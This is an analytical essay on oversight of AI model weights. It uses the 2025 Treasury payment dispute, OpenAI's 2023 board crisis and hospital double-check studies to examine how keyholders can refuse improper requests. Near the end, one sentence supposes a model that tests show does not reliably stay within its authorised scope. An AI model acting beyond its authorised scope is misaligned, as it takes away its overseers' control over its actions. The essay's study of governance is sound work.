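| 80 | 2 of 20 | 98% | 18 |

To tell which line describes a reviewer, someone has to examine the requests independently. A strict reviewer may also have a high approval rate, because people stop submitting requests they expect to fail. The Justice Department's withdrawals similarly raise the approval rate in the surveillance court's final figures. A refusal rate can mislead too, since a reviewer who rejected two requests in every 100 at random would also approve 98 per cent.

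Weight keyholders would probably review too few requests for their approval rates to reveal much. If a company makes 20 requests a year, a reviewer who refuses one in ten on average will approve all 20 in about 12 per cent of years. A year without a refusal is therefore only weak evidence of rubber-stamping, as a single refusal is of independence.

A company can learn more from other records. If it keeps the first draft of every request, it can see what changed after the keyholders asked questions. If two keyholders review the same requests without talking to each other, it can see how often they disagree. It could also occasionally plant a request that leaves out an important fact, available to anyone who asks, and see whether a keyholder asks for it. An outsider would have to run this test, because an executive who wanted compliant keyholders could use it to find out which ones don't ask.

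## The US Treasury payment dispute of 2025

The Treasury Secretary decides who sends out the US government's money, so an official who refuses a request can be replaced, whereas a police officer can't remove a judge who rejects a warrant. In January 2025, days after Donald Trump's second inauguration, aides to the incoming Secretary asked the career official in charge of payments, David Lebryk, to hold back foreign aid, including some payments that the responsible agency had already approved. Lebryk replied that he didn't believe Treasury had the legal authority. He announced his departure a week later, and one of the people who had pressed him soon took over his duties.

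### Who answers for a federal payment

Federal law splits responsibility for each payment between two people. A certifying officer at the agency that owes the money confirms that the payment is accurate and lawful, and a disbursing official, usually at Treasury, then sends it. Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service handles 87.8 per cent of the government's payments, worth $5.46 trillion a year, according to *Affidavit of Vona Robinson* (2025), sworn by the career official who oversees the bureau's payment operations.

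The certifying officer has the heavier duty. *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials*, a section of the U.S. Code, makes the officer responsible for the facts in the payment request, the arithmetic, and the legality of the payment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, explains that an officer who signs an inaccurate certificate is liable for the whole amount. For example, an officer who certified $60,000 for a training course that never took place would owe the government $60,000, despite having kept none of it.

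The disbursing official has far fewer things to check. Under the U.S. Code, this official may pay only when the head of the agency, or someone with the head's written authorisation, has certified the request. The official checks that the request is in proper form, that an authorised person certified it, and that the amounts are calculated correctly from the facts given, but someone else judges whether the course was worth $60,000.

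| | Certifying officer | Disbursing official |
|---|---|---|
| Works for | The agency that owes the money | Usually Treasury |
| Checks | Facts, amount and legality | Form, certification and arithmetic |
| Answers for | Illegal or incorrect payments, out of their own pocket | Paying without a valid certification |

The certifying officer therefore judges requests, though only on accuracy and law, and the disbursing official checks the procedure.

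Congress gave certifying officers two protections. An officer who doubts a payment can ask the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, for a decision before certifying it, and in most cases the law requires an answer. After a bad payment, the Comptroller General may excuse the officer from repaying it if the officer relied on official records and could not have found the mistake with reasonable care, for example because the supplier had forged the attendance list. The Comptroller General may also excuse the officer if the agency took on the debt in good faith, no law specifically prohibited the payment, and the government got something of value. Disbursing officials can get similar relief under *General authority to relieve accountable officials and agents from liability* if a payment did not result from bad faith or carelessness.

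In 1991 the Justice Department concluded that these powers violated the separation of powers and that the Comptroller General could not excuse executive branch officials. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Certifying Officer Training* now tells officers to petition their own agency instead. The opinion also covered advance decisions, so they are a less certain protection than the statute suggests. Congress has not changed the statute, so the U.S. Code still describes relief from the Comptroller General that officers can no longer get.

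As a result, an officer who made a payment at the leadership's urging may have to ask the same leadership for relief. Weight keyholders would be in a similar position if the company promised to cover their legal costs but let the executive they had refused decide whether to honour the promise.

These rules mostly concern money that went out when it should not have. A company would want its keyholders to have the same incentive, because the main danger is a wrongful release of weights. The rules offer less guidance when superiors ask an official to withhold a payment that is due, which is what Treasury's new leadership wanted.

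### The request and the refusal

The request depended on the fact that Treasury holds many payments for a time before anyone has certified them. An agency sends Treasury a file of payments, which waits in what staff call the landing zone. The bureau checks the file against databases of, for example, people who have died or whom the government has barred from receiving money. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *"DOGE" Access to Treasury Payment Systems Raises Serious Risks*, the agency has to resolve any problems the check finds. The agency then certifies the file, and the bureau pays.

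On 20 January, Trump ordered a pause in foreign aid. Lebryk, who had worked at Treasury for more than 35 years, was acting Secretary until the Senate confirmed Scott Bessent. Late on 24 January, Bessent's chief of staff, Daniel Katz, emailed Lebryk. *Musk associates sought to use critical Treasury payment system to shut down USAID spending*, by Polantz and Mattingly for CNN, describes the exchange from the account of someone familiar with it. Katz wanted Treasury to temporarily pause, "to the extent permitted by law", payment files from a programme at USAID, the foreign aid agency, that supported health systems in poorer countries. The State Department, which oversaw USAID, could then check whether the payments complied with the president's order.

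Katz also asked Lebryk to give Tom Krause access to the payment system so that Krause's team could act on the files themselves. Krause was the chief executive of the software company Cloud Software Group and led the Treasury team of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting initiative associated with Elon Musk.

Lebryk answered that he believed Treasury had no legal power to hold back a payment once an agency had certified it. He suggested that the State Department could rescind the payments itself, which would carry less legal risk. He also raised personal liability and copied in a Treasury lawyer. Krause wrote back in the middle of the night that Lebryk should consider "an equal alternative liability", and that a hold would give them time to consult the State Department.

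Lebryk told the new team that the decision belonged to another office, which he named, and took no position on foreign aid. Because his duty was narrow, he could refuse without relying on his opinion of the policy. If his job had been to judge the payments, he would have had to defend them on their merits, four days into a new presidency, to aides of a president who had promised to change them.

Lebryk's legal position was strong but open to dispute. The statute tells disbursing officials to pay "only" on certified requests, which plainly forbids paying without a certificate. It is less explicit about whether they must pay every certified request at once, and Katz had asked only for a temporary pause. Lebryk's reading that they must is the natural one, because the statute lists what a disbursing official may examine, and the merits of the payment are not on the list. The Center on Budget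 and Policy Priorities reads it the same way.

Krause's warning is harder to reconcile with the statutes. Under them, a disbursing official is accountable for paying without a proper certificate, and Lebryk was proposing to pay with one. In the passages CNN quoted, Krause didn't name a law that Lebryk would break. Such a threat can still work on someone who has to answer it alone at night, so Lebryk was right to bring in a lawyer at the start.

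### The administration's reasons

The first of the administration's two aims was to cut fraudulent and improper payments. Krause described this as his job in a court declaration quoted in emptywheel's *Thomas Krause Says Trump Had to Close USAID* (2025), a critical blog post. He cited GAO reports from before Trump took office. GAO has estimated that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. That is about 4 to 9 per cent of the $5.87 trillion that the government paid out in benefits, grants, loans, vendor payments and similar spending in the 2024 fiscal year. Treasury sees most of these payments, so it is a sensible place to look for dead recipients or bank accounts that belong to someone else.

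The second aim was to carry out the president's policies. Krause wrote in the same declaration that he was there to make Treasury "more responsive to the policy goals of this Administration". Elected leaders are entitled to expect this of a department, within the law. Bessent defended the team as "highly trained professionals" doing methodical work.

The January request served the second aim. Katz's stated concern was whether the payments fitted the president's order, and nothing in CNN's account suggests that anyone suspected fraud in the health programme. The purpose was to find payments to real recipients under a policy that had changed, rather than the false recipients a fraud check would look for.

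A weight keyholder could face a similarly mixed request, since a chief executive might want access to a model both for a safety audit that everyone supports and for something else. The company can limit the damage by restricting what the access allows, for example by letting someone run tests on the model without giving them a copy of the weights.

### Moving the hold to an earlier step

Treasury's leadership soon found a way around Lebryk's objection that did not require stopping a certified payment. On 26 January it approved a process for finding USAID files in the landing zone and flagging them to the State Department before certification, as Robinson described. The next day the State Department decided to intercept the files before they reached Treasury, which was close to what Lebryk had suggested.

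On 31 January, the leadership extended the idea to other agencies. Staff were to copy any incoming file that used one of four account codes. One code belonged to the Millennium Challenge Corporation, another foreign aid agency, and three to refugee assistance programmes at the Department of Health and Human Services. The State Department would review the copies the same day, while the originals were on hold. Bureau staff first searched for the files by hand, and Marko Elez, a software engineer on Krause's team, later helped to automate the work.

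The new process affected very few payments in its first days. On the morning of 7 February it flagged four refugee assistance files. By two o'clock the State Department replied that it had no authority over them, and the bureau paid them that day. On 10 February, the Millennium Challenge Corporation submitted a payment that went for review, and then asked the bureau not to process it. The judge in the later court case attributed this request to the State Department, but Robinson, whose statement she cites, attributed it to the corporation's own certifying official.

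Robinson swore that, to the best of her knowledge, the bureau had made every payment that an agency had properly certified. She gave the statement to support the government's defence, but she is a career official who gave it under penalty of perjury, and the detail about the State Department's lack of authority is unfavourable to the new process.

So the rule that Lebryk had cited was still intact. A disbursing official could follow it exactly, pay every certified request and find nothing to object to, while the new leadership decided what happened to a payment before it was certified. Much of this was proper, because an agency should be able to reconsider its own payments. It was less clearly proper for the State Department to hold up another department's money, even for a few hours, to find out whether it had any say over it.

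Despite Lebryk's refusal, USAID's foreign health aid payments stopped under the president's order. Lebryk had kept the decision with the agencies legally responsible for it, but those agencies answered to the same president. A keyholder who checks only the procedure can send a request back to the right decision-maker, but the result still depends on that person's independence.

### Access to the system itself

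Katz's other request, for access, mattered at least as much, because someone who can change the payment system doesn't need the cooperation of the official who runs it. Before the inauguration, the incoming team had asked to visit the Kansas City office that operates the system, and career officials had refused. A source told CNN that Bessent at first gave Krause's team unlimited access, over Lebryk's opposition. Within days, Treasury told senators that the access was read-only.

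Career staff had to work out the limits quickly. Gioeli (2025), the bureau's deputy commissioner in charge of technology, describes what they did in *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli*. He recognised that the team's plan risked disruption, exposure of sensitive data and misuse by an insider. His staff gave Elez a special laptop, the only machine that could connect to the payment systems, and logged his activity on it. They put copies of the source code in a separate environment where his changes could not reach the live systems. He was to have read-only access to data, and to use it at quiet times of day.

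On 5 February, staff connected Elez to the Secure Payment System database and mistakenly gave him permission to change its contents. They discovered and corrected the mistake the next morning, and Elez resigned later that day. Gioeli stated that Elez had used the database only in one supervised session, that he had apparently never known about the extra permission, and that the early review had found no unauthorised changes by him. In April 2026 GAO published preliminary findings that also describe an inadvertent, temporary grant of permission to create, modify and delete data.

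There is no evidence that the mistake did any harm, but it happened in an especially sensitive system. Agencies use the Secure Payment System to certify payments. Disbursing officials rely on those certifications as Bybit's executives relied on their screens, and someone who could rewrite the records might, in principle, make an uncertified payment look certified. An engineer who can edit a company's approval records for model weights could forge an approval in the same way.

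Haste contributed to the mistake. The executive order that created the DOGE teams gave agencies 30 days to set them up, but the Treasury team began work within days. A keyholder under pressure may well agree to a new arrangement and then have no time to make it safe.

### A new official in the same post

Lebryk announced on 31 January that he was leaving. CNN reported that the messages from Katz and Krause had frustrated him, and an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) linked his retirement to the request from Krause and DOGE for access to sensitive data. Krause stated in his declaration that Bessent gave him the duties of the Fiscal Assistant Secretary on 5 February, eleven days after Krause's email. That post oversees the bureau, and Lebryk had held it before he became acting Secretary. The Fiscal Times (2025) noted that Krause was still chief executive of Cloud Software Group.

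Krause was not eligible for the post when he received it because Treasury had hired him as a consultant, and federal rules bar consultants from supervising staff or serving in the chain of command. On 13 February, Treasury moved him to a different kind of appointment without these restrictions.

The payment statutes did little to prevent the change. Under *Payments* (2011), another part of the U.S. Code, the Secretary designates the Treasury officials who may disburse money, and can therefore choose people who are likely to agree with him. Civil service rules can make it hard to dismiss a career official, but they do not guarantee that the official keeps a particular duty. The protections described above cover repaying money, so they do not help an official who has lost the post for refusing a request. Most of the OpenAI directors who removed the company's chief executive in November 2023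 also lost their seats.

A successor does inherit the legal duty, so if Lebryk was right, Krause had no more authority than Lebryk to stop a certified payment. An advantage of the narrow role is that it is easy to tell whether a successor is performing it. The agency knows what it certified, and the intended recipient soon notices if the money does not arrive. A successor who judges requests could become more lenient without leaving such clear evidence. But with model weights, even a keyholder who ignored the procedure might escape notice, because copying a file does not leave anyone waiting for a missing payment.

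A company could make it less useful for an impatient executive to replace keyholders. The keyholders who received a request could keep it until they finished their review, so a new appointee would handle only later requests. The company could also automatically send every refusal, with its reasons, to the whole board or an outside auditor. The public learned what Lebryk had written because somebody described the emails to CNN, and a company shouldn't have to depend on someone doing the same.

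### What the courts decided

Two lawsuits challenged the new team's access. In Washington, the government agreed on 5 February that, apart from the usual staff, only Krause and Elez would have access, and that the court could order their access to be read-only. Two days later, 19 states sued in New York. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*, Judge Paul Engelmayer granted an emergency order on 8 February, pending a hearing before Judge Jeannette Vargas.

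On 21 February, Vargas (2025), in *State of New York v. Trump*, barred Treasury from giving anyone affiliated with DOGE access to systems that contain personal information or recipients' confidential financial details. She found that the states would probably succeed in showing that Treasury had acted arbitrarily, which in American administrative law covers decisions an agency has not properly thought through. In her view, the process had been rushed, although career staff had done what they could to limit the risk. The government argued that the president's orders made the work urgent, but she did not find it credible that Treasury needed two people who had been there for days, with no training on the payment systems, to carry out those orders.

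Vargas refused the states' request to stop Treasury from developing ways to halt payments. The states had sued over the security of their bank details, and their lawyers had told her that blocked funding was not part of the case, so an order about halting payments would not have remedied the harm they alleged. The ruling did not settle whether Treasury may hold back a payment that an agency has certified, which was the question Lebryk had taken a stand on.

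She also told Treasury how it might get the order lifted, giving it until 24 March to report on the team's training, vetting, legal status and reporting lines, and on its measures to reduce the risk. She noted that the faults she had found lay largely in the process and not in the substance of the decision. An agency can fix such faults by doing the same thing again more carefully, just as an executive can resubmit an incomplete request to a keyholder with the missing signature attached. Checking the procedure is still useful, because training and vetting do reduce the risk, but it would not stop an administration that was willing to take the time.

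According to the government's *Notice of Appeal*, Vargas modified the injunction on 11 April and again on 27 May, when the judge also refused to lift it.

### The executive order of March 2025

On 25 March 2025, Trump signed an order that gave Treasury a larger role in checking payments. *Protecting America's Bank Account Against Fraud, Waste, and Abuse* (2025) states that Treasury lacks sufficient controls to determine whether the payments it handles are proper. It directs the Treasury Secretary to have payments verified before agencies certify them. Agencies must send their files early enough for Treasury to screen them. The Secretary must also consider whether Treasury's chief disbursing officer should return payments that fail verification.

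The order suggests nine criteria, including whether the payee is alive, whether the bank account is open and belongs to the payee, whether the request carries a valid tax or identity number, and whether it cites the right contract. A clerk or a computer could apply most of these from records. Two of the nine also involve law, because they ask whether the agency had the money available when it made the commitment and whether Congress provided that money for the stated purpose. The order adds a check, but certifying officers remain responsible for the legality of payments.

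None of the criteria allows Treasury to reject a payment because the administration dislikes the programme. A longer list of factual checks is a reasonable answer to fraud and keeps Treasury's role procedural. But the Secretary writes the detailed instructions and can add checks that he and the White House budget director consider useful against fraud and improper payments. He must also set up a process for agencies to request exemptions, and granting them is likely to take judgment. Agency heads must comply with Treasury's requirements if they want it to disburse funds, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Protects America's Bank Account* (2025). The order, like the rules for the Clipper chip's escrow agents, creates no rights enforceable in court.

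The order would also subject more money to these checks. Other parts of the government made an estimated 181 million payments themselves in the 2024 fiscal year, worth more than $1.5 trillion, or about 22 per cent of all the money disbursed. The order directs the Secretary to reconsider the permissions that let some agencies make their own payments, and asks others, including the Defense Department, to have Treasury make all their payments except classified ones.

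A statute separates certifying payments from disbursing them. Only Congress can change that statute, and it did not change during the dispute. The administration largely controlled the steps before certification. Treasury's leadership changed them within two days of Lebryk's refusal, and the president changed them again two months later. A company could deliberately make the same distinction. The few rules that matter most, such as how many keyholders must approve a copy of the weights and who can remove a keyholder, could go in a document that the chief executive can't amend alone, while the forms and deadlines stay in ordinary policy.

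The government appealed on 31 July 2025, and the lawsuit was still unresolved a year later. A July 2026 version of the Oregon Department of Justice's *DOGE Access to Treasury Payment Systems* listed the two sides as still filing their written arguments. GAO was still investigating the team's access when it published its preliminary findings in April 2026.

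## OpenAI's board in November 2023

The Treasury Secretary could give a reluctant official's duties to somebody else, whereas the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, could dismiss the chief executive it oversaw. On Friday 17 November 2023, four directors dismissed Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four were giving up their seats.

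### The board's authority and its stated reason

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. It restructured in 2019 to raise capital, but the non-profit's board still governed the whole organisation. The board's six members in November 2023 were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three outside directors who held no shares in OpenAI. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

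OpenAI (2023) announced that after a "deliberative review process" the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. The announcement gave no examples. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and expected a "seamless transition". Brockman lost his position as chair of the board but was to stay on as president, and he quit the same day.

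Hardly anyone has disputed that the directors had the power to fire Altman. The issue came up again in 2026, when a jury heard Elon Musk's lawsuit claiming that Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich insiders. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a non-profit's directors oversee its managers and may fire a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), but a review commissioned by OpenAI had already found that the board had this discretion.

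The number of directors mattered as much as their legal powers. Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The board then had six members, so if the decision needed a majority of the full board, all four directors other than Altman and Brockman had to agree. A company can similarly change who is able to block a request by leaving keyholders' seats empty while keeping the written threshold the same.

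### What the directors say they did not know

McCauley told the court that the board's structure could resist pressure from investors but relied on the company's leadership to keep the directors informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Toner had given examples in a 2024 interview, which Transformer reproduced in *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*.

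One was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she said the directors discovered on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time and the mother of four of Elon Musk's children, testified that the whole board had voiced extreme concern about it, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge's live blog of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, have answered that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Both accounts may be accurate. Releasing a chat page for an older model may have looked like a small step to the staff, but the directors had no chance to decide whether it was.

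Toner also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well these worked or what needed to change. She said he had not disclosed that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that Altman said in court that he owned the fund temporarily for tax reasons and never received any money from it.

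The last example concerned Toner herself. In October 2023 she published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever, who later voted with her, thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave the board. Altman therefore had grounds to object, but Toner complained that he lied to other directors to get her removed. According to testimony at the trial, he told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign, and that director denied saying so.

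ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board". Toner conceded that Altman could always offer an innocent explanation for any single incident. The four directors acted because of the accumulated incidents, which are harder to explain to outsiders than one serious breach. Keyholders who had come to distrust a chief executive would have the same trouble, because the request in front of them might be unobjectionable on its own.

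### Evidence that mostly came from one person

In October 2023 the directors received information from executives other than Altman. Toner said that two of them told the directors they couldn't trust him, and described his behaviour as "psychological abuse". The outside directors asked Sutskever for supporting material, and he wrote them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to those three, in a form that would disappear, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them.

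Lawyers questioned Sutskever about the memo under oath in October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, posted on the forum LessWrong, he acknowledges that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. The memo also repeated things Murati had told him about other people, including a claim that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of an earlier job for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, and Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people the memo named, he replied, "It didn't occur to me."

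One unchecked claim in the memo was that Altman had lied to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about a safety review for a model called GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyers later alleged that Altman had released the model without the review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Sutskever never spoke to Kwon. He testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had thought he knew at the time. He now says that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

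Toner testified that the directors gave neither Altman nor Brockman a chance to answer, did not look at their personnel files, and consulted no investors or customers (Field and Lopatto 2026). After deciding that they couldn't rely on Altman's account of the company, the directors relied heavily on Murati's. Her account may well have been accurate, but they were no better able to test it than his.

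The directors told almost nobody except their lawyers because, Toner said, Altman would do everything in his power to undermine the board if he had any inkling of their plans. Any witness they questioned might have warned him. If directors had always questioned staff and requested files, they would have had less need for secrecy, because Altman would have learned nothing from one more question.

Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. But according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, he also told the jury in 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, which would have left time to check some of it.

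### From Friday to Tuesday

On the Friday the directors told Altman that he had not been consistently candid and would not go into why, by his account. He testified that he warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they replied it was too late to stop. The events of the next days, most of which Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, set out for a law journal, moved quickly:

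| Day | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The board dismisses Altman. Brockman resigns, and reporters hear of three more departures, including the director of research |
| Saturday 18 November | Sources tell reporters that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wants Altman back |
| Sunday 19 November | The board replaces Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch |
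| Monday 20 November | Microsoft announces that Altman and Brockman will lead a new research lab there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threaten to follow them |
| Tuesday 21 November | OpenAI announces an agreement for Altman to return under a new board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo |

SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported the Friday departures the same day. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

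The directors also held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies, with Anthropic taking over the leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea but recalled that none of the other directors opposed it. Toner testified that it was worth considering "among our set of difficult options". The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Had they succeeded, four people would have decided over a weekend to put OpenAI's models under a competitor's control. Proposals for weight keyholders are mostly meant to guard against a chief executive, but the board that oversees the chief executive can also make requests that someone ought to examine.

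### The letter, the share sale and Microsoft's offer

In their letter, the employees told the directors that the board's conduct showed it "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They demanded that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, one of them Taylor, bring back Altman and Brockman, and resign. Otherwise they might leave for Microsoft, which they said had assured them of jobs for everyone. They also rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe.

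Murati, who had supplied most of the memo's evidence, was the first name on the letter. Lightcap and Kwon, whose supposed statements the memo had relied on, were among the first to sign after her. By Murati's account, Sutskever also signed a petition for Altman's return. Within three days of the dismissal, the directors had lost the support of the people whose complaints they had acted on.

Nearly 670 of 700 employees signed the petition, about 96 per cent, and Taylor has since cited the figure as evidence that the staff wanted Altman back. Many probably did, but the count doesn't show how many signed out of loyalty and how many for money or out of fear. Toner said that some employees were about to make a lot of money from a tender offer, an arranged sale in which they could sell some of their shares. She also said that colleagues had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were afraid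 of what he would do if he returned. When a petition lists names, the people who don't sign are conspicuous, especially once most of their colleagues have signed.

Microsoft's offer greatly reduced the risk of signing, because employees who threatened to resign had another job waiting. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he was worried about Altman and his colleagues starting a new company, and that he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology". He also had a large investment to protect, and had to reassure customers that everything would not crumble if OpenAI disappeared. He told them that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", meaning that it supplied OpenAI's computing power, sold access to its models and built its own products on them. Microsoft had no vote on the board that dismissed Altman, but the job offer and these ties gave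 it a great deal of influence.

McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Toner said that people inside the company thought they had only two options, Altman's immediate return with a board of his choosing or the destruction of the company. When executives told the directors that destroying the company would be contrary to its mission, Toner replied, as Sutskever remembers it, that it could be consistent with the mission. He thought that this might be true in some extreme case but was definitely not true then. Her reply was a defensible reading of a non-profit's duties, but it was a disastrous message for the company's 700 employees.

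In an interview the next month, Toner accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman, Fortune (2023) reported.

### What the review found

The agreement that brought Altman back led to an inquiry. Taylor and Summers chaired a committee of the new board that hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December. The firm interviewed dozens of people, examined more than 30,000 documents and reported in March 2024. OpenAI published only a summary, and Toner and McCauley complained that employees, the press and the public could not see the full report.

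According to the summary, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman. It found that the Friday statement had accurately given the directors' reasons, and that they had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. They had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith (OODAloop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster*, 2024). Altman rejoined the board.

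WilmerHale's main conclusion was that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The second finding means only that the directors could lawfully have kept him. It leaves open whether they had good enough reason to dismiss him, which is the question a body with discretion exists to answer.

The finding about safety doesn't contradict Toner either, because she did not claim that any particular product was dangerous. She complained that the directors could not find out whether products were safe, because they didn't trust what the chief executive told them about the checks. A keyholder might refuse a request for weights on the same ground, and would need to explain in advance that being unable to verify a request is a reason to refuse it.

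### Four separate weaknesses

The directors' lack of information mostly made their decision worse. They had no checked and documented case to show Altman's supporters. With better evidence, they would also have known how the staff were likely to react.

OpenAI's board lost the argument that weekend largely because the one sentence of explanation it had prepared was too vague for anyone to assess. It may have had a good reason to withhold the rest, since most of the evidence came from Murati, whom it had just put in charge. But before the announcement, it could have settled what it was able to publish or asked its witnesses to support it publicly. Keyholders who refuse to release weights can explain themselves more easily, because they can usually cite a missing fact about the request, such as who will control the new site, without exposing a colleague.

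The directors also had too little help. They consulted lawyers and had advisers, whom WilmerHale later interviewed, but no one appears to have gone through the memo and questioned the people it named. Nobody was ready to run the company if Murati sided with Altman. The review the new board ordered shows what outside investigators could do with three months and full access.

The remaining weakness was outside the directors' control. The three outside directors owned no shares, so refusing to take Altman back cost them nothing, but it could have cost employees their share sale and Microsoft its investment. Sutskever, the only one of the four with a stake, testified that he was not worried about losing it. He has since estimated its value at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News. Financial independence protected the directors' judgment, but it also meant that the people with the most to lose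 were on the other side of the dispute and had their own ways to apply pressure. More information, a better statement and a larger staff would not have changed that.

Keyholders who refuse a request would be in a somewhat stronger position than OpenAI's board was. To make its dismissal of Sam Altman work, the board needed a new chief executive and a staff willing to work for that person. Keyholders can refuse to release weights without anyone's cooperation, because the file stays where it is and employees who leave in protest can't take it with them. Employees could still demand new keyholders, and the company could well give in, which is much the same reason the directors lost their seats.

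### Whether the pressure corrected a mistake

Many people at OpenAI would instead say that four directors with little experience made a bad decision on unchecked evidence, and that the people who knew the company best corrected it. Much of the later testimony supports their criticism of the process. Murati, one of the board's own witnesses, said that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", and that she wanted Altman back.

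But Murati did not withdraw her complaints. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She testified that problems with him persisted after his return. McCauley and Toner testified that they could not rely on what he told them, and Zilis, who had left the board by then, also had complaints about what he kept from it. Altman denied deceiving anyone, and Taylor and Summers have said they found him highly forthcoming in their first six months. The trial did not settle whether he had deceived people, because it concerned Musk's claims about the charity. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed those claims.

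The directors probably had a real problem and handled it badly. The employees were well placed to judge the handling, but they hadn't seen the memo and could not know whether its charges were true. The letter, the share sale and the offer of jobs did not depend on whether they were. If the directors had spent three months gathering first-hand evidence, a fuller explanation might have kept some of the staff on their side, but employees would still have wanted to sell their shares and Microsoft would still have wanted to keep the team. Pressure of this kind can reverse a bad decision, but it would be nearly as strong if the decision were good.

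A slower decision might have served everyone better. The board could have put Altman on leave, immediately commissioned an outside inquiry, and promised to publish its conclusions. Some employees would still have rebelled, but the directors would have been asking them to wait for an answer rather than accept one. Keyholders can take this approach more easily, because they can usually delay a request for weights while they investigate without putting anyone's job at risk.

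### Decisions that the leadership accepts

The dismissal tested the board's authority because Altman and most of the staff opposed it. By contrast, a chief executive might well agree to shelve a new model, even at some commercial cost, if internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

Such a decision would not show whether anyone at the company could have stopped the release against the leadership's wishes. Suppose one company's safety reviewers would refuse to approve a dangerous model whatever the chief executive wanted, and another company's reviewers always agree with the chief executive. If the chief executive also wants to hold the model back, both companies hold it back. They act differently only when the leadership wants to release a model that the first company's reviewers would reject. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo may have been such a case, but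 the director who put it in writing never found out whether the review took place.

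## Experiments on second checks and on refusing authority

In his memo to the OpenAI directors, Sutskever repeated what Murati told him without asking the people involved, so his second opinion depended on hers. Researchers have counted how often second opinions in hospitals catch a mistake, and psychologists have counted how many people refuse when somebody in charge asks for something wrong. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on people who guard model weights, so the nearest evidence comes from nurses, programmers and university students.

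### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a child's medicine before one of them gives it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a paediatric hospital and recorded how each dose was checked. A reviewer who didn't know how a dose had been checked then compared it with the patient's records to find errors.

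The researchers called a check independent if the second nurse worked without hints, and primed if the first nurse shared information that might influence the second, such as the expected dose. Hospital rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did these checks about 94 per cent of the time, but only 36 of the checks, or 1 per cent, were independent.

The required checks made no measurable difference. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double-check, but the data were consistent with anything from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. For the other 1,577 doses a second check was optional, and nurses chose to do one 416 times. The odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those doses, a statistically significant difference. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help has a real doubt, and the colleague looks harder. Or careful nurses may ask more often, which an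 observational study can't rule out.

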